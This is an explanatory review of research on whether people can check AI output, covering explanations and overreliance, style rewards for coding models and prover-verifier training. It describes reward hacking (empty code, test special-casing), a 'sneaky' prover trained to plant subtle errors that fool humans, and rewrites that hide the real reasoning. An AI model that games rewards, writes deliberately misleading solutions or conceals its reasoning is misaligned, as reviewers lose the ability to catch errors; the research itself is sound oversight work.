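Suppose a user asks an AI how much three €8 mugs cost with a €5 voucher. The AI highlights "three", "€8" and "€5 voucher" in different colours, then writes "3 × 8 + 5 = €29" with the 3, 8 and 5 in the matching colours. The colours let the reader see quickly that the answer uses every fact, but they don't show that the AI added the voucher instead of subtracting it.

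Nguyen and colleagues took 60 right and 60 wrong highlighted answers to maths and reading problems and made a copy of each without the highlights. Both copies had the same wording, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of form alone. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer.

| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
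| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Greater trust explains much of this, but the students also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with sensitivity (d′) falling from about 1.4 to 1.1. Their scores varied a lot, and a rough calculation from that variation suggests that the loss on wrong answers is probably real, while the gain on right ones could easily be chance.

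Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still make people more accurate in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. That is correct if all mistakes count equally. If an AI is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 answers, highlights would lead people to reject about five fewer right ones and approve about two more wrong ones. The version without highlights is better if approving a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it surely does in code that handles payments.

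Asking for highlights also made the models more accurate, reducing the average error rate on four sets of arithmetic problems from 12.5% to 9.8%. However, people missed 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If those rates applied to the arithmetic problems, reviewers would miss 4.4 wrong answers per 100 problems with highlights, up from 3.5 without. The models are old, and newer ones may gain less accuracy from the format.

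Colour doesn't always mislead, since colour-coded layouts helped students find errors in Zhou and colleagues' study. But those students had to name the faulty step, and nearly every solution they saw was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' students only had to say yes or no, and the highlights may have looked like proof that someone had already done the checking.

### Do explanations make people trust AI too much?

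Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes conflicting research on whether explanations reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can help people use AI more efficiently, while Bansal and colleagues found that some kinds increase overreliance.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to explain the conflict. An AI had filled in a table of facts about three news articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the entries wrong. They randomly gave 162 people one of three aids for judging the entries: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched each entry, or an AI-written explanation.

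The catch and false alarm rates below are calculated from the share of entries that people accepted and the share they judged correctly.

| Aid | Entries accepted | Judged correctly | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

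The share of correct verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the explanation caught about half as many errors. The ability to tell errors from correct output was similar with all three aids (d′ between about 1.8 and 2.0), so these people had mostly become less suspicious. That is still a problem for a team that relies on reviewers to catch errors.

The explanations also came from a second AI that the researchers had asked to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. But the instructions told participants that this AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A real second check might have worked better.

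In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But few people open the sources an AI gives them, so links may help less in ordinary work than in an experiment.

### Longer answers sound more certain

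If explanations mostly add trust, shorter ones should add less. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

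People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a typical participant had a 54% chance of being more confident in the right one with long explanations and a 57% chance with single-sentence ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is the best evidence in favour of concision, but it comes from readers who couldn't check much. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. Readers who can judge whether a hundred-word physics explanation is right may need all of it, even though it is no use to those who can't.

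The sentence about certainty was more useful. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could learn little of this from the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues, who used smaller models and mostly AI raters, did not find the same benefit. Hedging only the model's least certain answers worked no better than hedging all of them. A short "I'm not sure" is useful only if the model's confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong.

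### What a short answer leaves out

Code shows how brevity can hide an error without removing anything. Suppose the shop lets customers leave a comment with or without a star rating, and wants to show each product's average rating. An AI writes this:

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    return sum(r.stars or 0 for r in reviews) / max(len(reviews), 1)
```

Here is the same calculation written out:

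```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    total = 0
    for review in reviews:
        if review.stars is None:
            stars = 0
        else:
            stars = review.stars
        total += stars
    if len(reviews) == 0:
        return 0
    return total / len(reviews)
```

Both versions count a comment without stars as a rating of zero. A product with two five-star ratings and one such comment gets an average of 3.3 instead of 5. In the long version, one line checks whether the rating is missing and the next sets it to zero, so a reviewer has a chance to object. In the short version, the same decision is four characters (`or 0`). Here a logical expression replaces an if-statement, which is the pattern that Langhout and Aniche's students misread most often. A limit on the number of lines would favour this pattern.

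Prose can hide an error more thoroughly, because a summary can drop the problem altogether. Suppose the shop asks an AI to compare two couriers. The full report says that Courier B's parcels arrived a day sooner on average, that the figures cover March to May, and that there are no figures for December, when the shop sends a third of its orders. The summary reads:

> Courier B delivers a day faster than Courier A, so the shop should switch.

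The manager would have to ask which months the figures cover to find the fault, but has no reason to ask because nothing in the summary looks wrong. The AI reviewers in Litvak's experiment also failed to catch omissions.

The missing caveat would have cost almost nothing:

> Courier B delivered a day faster from March to May. We have no December figures.

This version is one word longer than the first. The problem was what got cut, which a word limit doesn't control. A better rule would protect certain details from cutting, such as the period or sample a figure covers, the assumptions behind a recommendation, and known gaps in the evidence.

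### Clarity for checking and clarity for persuading

A defender of style constraints can reply that these experiments tested the wrong kind of clarity. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check, such as retrieved paragraphs, from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete, such as a fluent justification.

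The AI could describe its rating function in either way:

> This function accurately calculates the average star rating for each product.

> Two five-star ratings and one comment without stars give an average of 3.3.

Both sentences are short and plain, but only the second gives a result the reader can disagree with. A reader who sees only the first has to trust the code.

An AI can also argue against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem. The five groups had 25 people each, who judged four right and four wrong answers. The table adds d′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

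| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |

People who saw both sides approved the fewest wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning were at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were more trusting, so they accepted more of both. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only showing both sides improved people's ability to tell the two apart. With 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be chance.

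Showing both sides is still the more promising format for a reviewer, since approving wrong work usually does more harm than questioning good work. But it takes more words than a one-sided case, and a model may invent weak objections to a correct answer. The summary did slightly worse than the full reasoning it came from, which fits the worry about omission but is far from proof of it.

Making existing content easier to follow may not be enough to help reviewers judge it, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. When Zhu and colleagues simplified the explanations that three models gave for their grade-school maths answers, AI raters judged the answers less well for all three models. Adding outside information did help the raters.

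### When polish helps and when it harms

How much an explanation helps reviewers depends largely on how well they can work out the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. People who said they already knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and between 62% and 79% with one. When people thought they could solve the problem given time, they were right 47% of the time with no explanation, 52% with the short summary, 62% with the full reasoning and 64% with an explanation that gave both sides.

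These subgroups are small, but the 19 undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' side study fit the pattern. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's explanation. Reviewers who know the subject may do best to form a view before reading the AI's explanation. Reviewers who know less need the explanation, but it can also mislead them most easily.

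The complexity of the claim also matters. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people given three paragraphs, but that difference was not quite significant. A short extract can be enough to check a short claim, but reviewers may need most of the source text to check a summary.

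Polish does the most harm when it removes signs that an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong arguments more consistent, and Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in a model called Tulu. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that AI raters had misjudged without an explanation. Given Tulu's explanations, the raters judged 72% of these answers correctly before the model went through a stage of preference training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made bad explanations more fluent, which would have removed a useful clue for the raters.

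Editing a document for consistency could have the same effect. Suppose the AI's first draft of the shop's returns policy gives customers 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another. A reviewer who noticed the contradiction would look up the right figure. If the right figure is 30 but the AI changes it to 14 to match the other paragraph, the text is clearer, but the policy is still wrong and the only visible sign of the error is gone. An AI that edits its own work should therefore report each contradiction it finds and let someone who knows the policy choose the figure.

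## How can a model be trained to write output that people can check?

A developer can reward a model for following style rules, or for producing work that a checker can judge correctly. Style rewards are easier to set up, but a model can often earn them without helping a reviewer. The best-tested alternative is to train a strong model together with a much weaker one that learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the main experiment, people judged the resulting solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to get the right answer, but no more accurately than those the model wrote before either kind of training.

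### Adding style to the reward

The simplest method adds a style score to a correctness score:

reward = C + w × S

C might be the share of tests that a program passes, and S might be a style score between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how much correctness the developer would give up for better style. With w = 0.2, raising the style score from 0 to 1 adds as much to the reward as passing another 20% of the tests.

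The style score can come from a length penalty, a code-quality metric such as cyclomatic complexity, or a rubric (a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the output). Training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including shortcuts the developer didn't foresee. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking.

Suppose the shop asks an AI to read the quantity that a customer types into an order form. A careful version might be:

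```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    try:
        quantity = int(text)
    except ValueError:
        return None
    if quantity < 1:
        return None
    return quantity
```

If the customer types "two" or "-3", this function returns `None`, and the checkout can ask for a proper number. A shorter version leaves out the error handling:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text)
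```

Both versions pass every test if the tests use only ordinary quantities, such as 3. Suppose the style score starts at 1 and loses 0.05 for each line. The careful version then has a style score of 0.6 and a total reward of 1.12, while the short one has a style score of 0.9 and a total reward of 1.18. Training would favour the short version, which lets a customer order −3 mugs at €8 each, for a total of −€24. A complexity metric would favour it too, because its cyclomatic complexity is 1 rather than 3. The reviewer has less code to read but has to notice that the check for negative quantities is missing.

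A model can also game a metric that averages over functions. If a program consists of one function with a complexity of 10, the model can add nine one-line functions, each with a complexity of 1. The average falls from 10 to 1.9, although the difficult function hasn't changed. Scoring only the most complex function would prevent this, but the model could then cut that function at arbitrary points and pass half-finished results between the pieces. A reviewer would have to read all the pieces together to understand any of them.

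Length penalties can also teach a model to leave out explanations. Suppose a customer returns a mug, and the AI writes, "Refund €6.40, because the €8 mug was bought with a 20% voucher." A manager who knows that the voucher was for a different item can spot the mistake. If the AI writes only "Refund €6.40", it scores higher for brevity, but the manager has no explanation to check.

A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to count, such as whether a function's name describes what it does. But the grading model may accept superficial evidence, as a hurried person might. If one criterion is "handles unusual input", a comment saying that the code does this might earn the point even if no code does. Roytburg and colleagues found that reward models barely favoured the traces that helped weaker readers, which is another reason not to assume that a grading model will favour what a reviewer needs.

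### Training coding models on quality scores

Researchers have already seen a model exploit this kind of reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes REAL, a method that uses automatic detectors to find security and maintainability problems in a model's code. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, the model produced empty code or comments when the reward depended on quality alone. An empty program has no flaws to detect, so REAL also rewards the model for code that works.

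Simply adding the two may not be enough. With w = 0.5, an empty program with a perfect style score earns 0.5, while an untidy program that passes 40% of its tests and has a style score of 0.1 earns 0.45. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends a stricter design in which secondary rewards count only if the code runs correctly. For example:

reward = 1 + w × S if the program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise

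The empty program now earns nothing. But the short version of `parse_quantity` still beats the careful one, because both pass. A model can also write code that works only for the tests. If the tests for the shop's shipping charge use orders of €20 and €80, this function passes both:

```python
def shipping(amount):
    return 5 if amount == 20 else 0
```

The code is short and simple, but it gives free shipping on a €30 order. *Beyond Passing Tests* makes the same point about special-cased solutions, which can count as correct but are impossible to maintain. Better tests would catch this error, so a developer who wants a style reward to work should probably improve the tests too.

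Training a model to write in a better style doesn't have to make its output less correct. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns (2025) built a library of code-quality measures and used it as a reward in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt and strengthens the better ones. Code quality improved, and the model solved problems at least as well as a control model trained without the quality reward. After training, the better style requires no extra work each time the model writes code. However, a better quality score doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors.

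Other projects take the style score from a linter, a program that scans code for likely mistakes and breaches of style rules. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of four parts as the reward: a grammar check, a score from the linter Ruff, a term that discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, and an optional reward for the task at hand. The developer can adjust each weight separately.

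*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, one of which is the score from a linter called Pylint, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Pylint checks for problems such as unused variables, unreachable code and excessive complexity. By default, it deducts points in proportion to the number of problems it finds per statement, so doubling the number of statements with harmless padding halves the deduction. The researchers chose this reward partly because these problems often go along with code that doesn't work. They used style to encourage correctness, which is a reasonable goal but different from helping a reviewer.

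The word "quality" can mean that code is correct or that it is clear. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that one method, LPO, uses "code quality" to mean how often a model solves a problem within a set number of attempts. A reader could easily mistake an improvement on that measure for evidence of clearer code.

Training for one quality can also damage another. Only 15 of the 124 studies in the review measured qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. Repeated security fixes made LPO's examples of secure code overengineered, and models trained on them became less useful for coding. A reviewer of such overengineered code might face fewer security flaws but have more trouble finding the ones that remain.

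Some researchers have trained reward models to judge the readability and maintainability of code directly. One set of these, Themis, judges more than the usual criterion of whether code works. But the review found no well-documented study that used such a model as a training reward and then measured readability and maintainability independently. Without an independent measure, researchers can't tell whether the code has improved or the trained model has only learned to write code that the reward model scores highly.

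### What developers ask of their own models

The companies that build leading models publish documents on how those models should behave, and some of the requirements affect human review. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft should guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

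Visible reasoning is useful only if someone can follow it. A model required to show its reasoning could comply by writing thousands of words that no reviewer has time to read.

In the summary of its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should act, Anthropic asks them not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". Code review is a small-scale example of such a mechanism, and a model that hid a known bug from its reviewer would clearly undermine it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that writes correct code that is hard to follow. In the constitution itself, Anthropic explains that it put precision ahead of accessibility because Claude is the primary reader. A model that writes for a busy reviewer might need to put accessibility first.

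In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Both changes could help a reviewer. If the shop's instructions wrongly say that orders above €50 ship free, an AI that questions the rule may prevent an error that even tidy code would repeat.

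These principles are too broad to serve as a reward by themselves. To score a particular function or plan, a developer still needs either style rules or a test of whether a checker can judge the work.

### A game between a strong model and a weak checker

The second approach trains a model with feedback from a checker and doesn't specify a style. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used two models from OpenAI's now-old GPT-4 family. The stronger model, the prover, solves a maths problem and shows its working. The weaker one, the verifier, reads the solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover gets a higher reward when the verifier gives a correct solution a high score, so training favours whatever way of writing the verifier can follow.

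That reward alone would not be enough, because a verifier that accepts everything gives the prover no reason to be clear. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define checkability by two properties. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, where 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection.

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
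- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover of the same type, the verifier gives any incorrect solution a score of 0.

Perfect soundness means catching every error, even when a model has tried to disguise it. A verifier that rejects everything meets this standard but is useless, while one that accepts everything can satisfy completeness but not soundness. Real models can't meet either standard perfectly, so the experiment's goals were high accuracy on helpful solutions and few wrong approvals under a limited set of attacks.

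To test soundness, the same prover plays a second role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky". The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The prompt specifies the role and, for the sneaky role, calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

### One round of training

The experiment in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) used grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the solver must find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. The answer is 45. Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing set, then gave half of the combined set to the prover and half to the verifier.

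A round has two phases.

**The verifier learns first.** It sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round these come from the prover's starting version, and in later rounds some of them come from the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier learns by comparing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. If it scores them V₁ and V₂, the chance it gives to the first being the better one is

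1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

Training raises this chance. If the correct solution scores 1.4 and the incorrect one 0.8, for example, the chance is 65%, which leaves the verifier much room to improve.

**Then the prover learns.** It writes several solutions to each problem in its assigned role, and the verifier scores them. The reward depends on how far each score is above or below the average for that batch. Suppose the prover happened to write the same four solutions in both roles, and the verifier gave them these invented scores:

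| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every step written out | 1.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Correct, but hard to follow | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, with one small slip | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong and rambling | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If a solution scores above average, its reward is the margin above the average when it suits the role, and minus that margin when it doesn't. A solution at or below average gets −1. Correct but confusing work therefore gets the same penalty as nonsense, so the reward encourages clarity without specifying length, headings or word choice.

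The next round begins with a verifier that has gone back to its starting state. It trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round should stop working in the next. OpenAI's examples for Shawna's father show how the prover's mistakes changed:

| Role and round | Shawna's age | Father's age |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, rounds 1 and 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
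| Sneaky, round 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 36 |
| Sneaky, round 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |

In round 1, anyone who knows the five times table can see the error. In round 3, all the arithmetic is right, but the prover has multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. A reader has to compare the working with the question to notice the mistake.

The helpful solutions changed too. Before this training, the model gave Shawna's age as 3², which produces the right number only because Aliya is 3. The later solutions are much longer and restate each relationship before using it. This is only one example, but it suggests that a reward for checkability can favour words that a length penalty would remove.

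### Why the game works in theory

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game leads to a complete and sound verifier. In that version, the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would perform worse. The game therefore reaches equilibrium only when the verifier accepts no wrong solutions and accepts the helpful prover's correct ones.

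The proof assumes that a prover can give any solution to any problem, and that a solution that suits its role always earns more than one that doesn't. Real language models don't meet the first condition, and the experiment's reward violates the second. In the table above, the helpful prover gets −1 for a correct but confusing solution and only −0.4 for a convincing wrong one.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the helpful prover credit for being convincing only when its solution was correct, much like the gated reward that the survey recommends for code. This worked worse than their main reward, and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two prover roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. A very small model had little trouble telling the roles apart throughout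 training with this reward. With the main reward, it could do so in the early rounds but was close to guessing by the last.

Style constraints can make a checker unreliable if correct outputs in the training data tend to have one layout and wrong outputs another. The checker can then score well by judging the layout, but fail when a wrong output has the layout typical of correct ones.

### Choosing a verifier

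The verifier has to be weak enough to need a clear explanation but strong enough to follow one. In the experiment, training went similarly with verifiers whose training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's.

At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated offers to "define some useful concepts" and ended with a total of 385 dollars. The model had learned to sound like it was explaining without giving the content of an explanation. A rubric for clarity could also produce this kind of failure.

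When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They acknowledge that with better settings, training might have succeeded for both the largest and the smallest verifiers.

They tested the others by training new sneaky provers from scratch. Once a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute had completed the first round, none of these attacks beat it within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack kept beating a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4. A developer would need to repeat such attacks as methods improve, because a verifier that survives three kinds of attack may fail against a fourth.

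### What happened when people checked the solutions

The small verifier was only a stand-in for the people the method was meant to help. In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions to grade-school problems, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Their instructions were to judge the whole solution, not just its final answer, and to guess if they ran out of time. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance.

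Unlike the students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so a contractor who approved or rejected everything would have scored about 50%. The assignment was random. Contractors did not learn whether their verdicts were right and worked for no more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue.

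Kirchner and colleagues first tested a model trained only to get the right answer. Contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those it had written before this training. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reviewer matters most.

The solutions had become longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors had only 45 seconds, so the length may have hindered them as much as the confusing text did. A length limit might have prevented some of the damage, but the experiment didn't test one.

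Training for correctness doesn't always do this much harm, as Wen and colleagues showed when they tested a perfect reward. The amount of harm may depend on how long training continues after the model has learned to get most answers right, since nothing then stops its writing from drifting. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped their correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

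The prover-verifier game had a better result. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on, and by the end they judged them about as well as they had judged the model's solutions from before training. The model also became substantially better at maths, though not as good as a model trained for correctness alone.

Accuracy rose over the rounds but only returned to its starting level, so the early rounds must have made solutions harder to check, and the later rounds reversed this. The game therefore looks like a way to keep a model's work checkable while its ability improves. There is no evidence yet that it can make work easier to check than the human-written maths the model first learned from.

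The results also combine correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers. A rise from 80% to 85% could therefore mean that the share of incorrect solutions contractors caught rose by 10 percentage points, or that the share of correct solutions they rejected fell by 10 points. Only the first would be much help to a team worried about wrong approvals.

### Solutions designed to mislead

The main test covered the helpful prover's unintended mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later rounds more than the earlier ones.

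In the pilot, contractors judged sneaky solutions fairly well at first but got worse over the rounds, apparently because the errors became harder to spot. An early solution about selling lemonade speculated at length about the seller's relatives. In a later one, two flatmates needed paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covered 400. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three. Everything else followed logically from that error, so a contractor without a calculator had to question that one division to catch it.

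This supports the idea that solutions which fool a small model also tend to fool people. Training also makes the model better at producing errors that people miss. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so a developer who releases the helpful one should check that users can't prompt it into the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply subtle errors for training AI critics. It could also supply errors to plant in experiments on human reviewers.

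The pilot also tested rewarding the model for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. The pilot's flaws make this weak evidence, but it does not support rewarding a model just for persuading a checker, even one that keeps learning from its mistakes.

### From school maths to code and documents

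Grade-school maths suits this method because solutions tend to follow a standard pattern and the problems are easy enough for most adults to solve themselves. A reviewer couldn't work out a 1,000-line code change themselves in 45 seconds, or even in an hour. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, so they couldn't test whether a model that learns to write checkable maths also writes checkable code.

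A small model may also be a worse stand-in for the reader outside math. It can follow 5 × 9 = 45 as well as a hurried contractor can, but the small models that Roytburg and colleagues asked to check science questions probably lacked the knowledge to judge the facts. Such a verifier might reward a prover for leaving out technical detail that an expert reviewer would need.

Later researchers have changed parts of the game. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a separate model write the checkable version. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work by Amit and colleagues in which a fixed verifier, written by people, questions the model about each answer during use. This verifier keeps checking after training, whereas the contractor in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment worked alone. But someone must be able to write down the rules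 for checking, which is easier for a calculation than for a business plan.

The hardest requirement to meet outside maths is a reliable set of correct answers. Tests can provide them for code, but only for the cases they cover. If no test includes an order of exactly €50, the shop's faulty program is labelled correct. The verifier then learns to accept it, and the helpful prover earns its highest reward for making the program as convincing as possible.

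## How much capability does checkable output cost?

A model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Later experiments suggest that developers can avoid most of this loss by letting a model solve the problem and then tidying the solution. Small losses still matter, because if a model makes twice as many mistakes, its reviewers have to halve the share they miss to keep the number of undetected mistakes the same.

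### The first measurement

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) describes three drawbacks of making an AI system behave as intended: worse performance, more expensive development, and a later release. The legibility tax is a loss of performance compared with a model trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues were the first to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its output must be checkable. They trained a model to convince a much weaker checker with correct solutions. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model without the checkability requirement, so it gave twice as many wrong answers.

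The experiment may have overestimated the loss of capability. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be "overly pessimistic" because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. The same model also played the sneaky role, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the two kinds of training interfered with each other.

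The models are also old. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four later models on similar problems, and each solved at least 90%. Requiring checkable output might cause a current model to lose almost no accuracy on school maths but more on work near the limit of its ability.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee split the job between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that a smaller verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. As in the original game, the translator also has a sneaky role, trying to get a wrong answer past the verifier.

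The solver and translator both started as Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. All are small and very old. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

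The gap between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the joint method is less fair. The joint model had to write its checkable solution without any rough working first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of its low score. They also stopped training it after four rounds, but trained the translator for eight.

Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so nobody knows whether the rewrites are easier to check. They judged from samples that the rewrites became shorter and better structured. In one worrying sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total.

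| Version | Today's loans | Total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's working | 3 × 42 = 126 | 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
| Faithful rewrite after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | (missing) | 168 |
| Sneaky rewrite after eight rounds | 3 × 42 = 126 | (missing) | 126 |

The faithful rewrite leaves out the addition. Every step in both rewrites is correct, so a reader who checks only the written steps can't tell which answer is right. Anyone can add 42 to 126, but a missing step in a long plan or calculation would be much harder to fill in.

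### Can a rewrite hide the real reasoning?

Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. They also prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. The solver could reach the right answer by luck, and the translator could then write a sound argument for it.

In maths, it does little harm if a solution doesn't show how the model found it, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader judge whether it is correct, from an explanation of how the model arrived at it.

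The difference matters more for a business recommendation. Suppose the shop's AI recommends Courier B because it misread Courier A's price as €60 instead of €6. A second model rewrites the recommendation, leaving out the price and citing Courier B's faster deliveries instead. The manager checks the delivery times, finds them accurate and approves the switch, unaware that the recommendation was based on a wrong price.

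The translator must also keep wrong answers, which creates another problem. A rewrite of a wrong answer scores −2 if the verifier rates it no more convincing than average. A more convincing rewrite also loses points, but with four rewrites per problem it can't score below about −1.7. Training therefore penalizes an unconvincing version of a wrong answer more than a fairly convincing one.

A team using this method should keep the solver's original working and check that the rewrite follows the same steps. Checking only the final answer would miss both the wrong price and the missing addition.

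### What strict formats cost

Researchers have studied how much output formats reduce a model's capability in more detail than they have studied the effect of legibility. Most of the work on formats is about JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a labelled field so that software can read it. A template for human reviewers makes a similar demand on the model, which has to fill in fixed fields as well as solve the problem.

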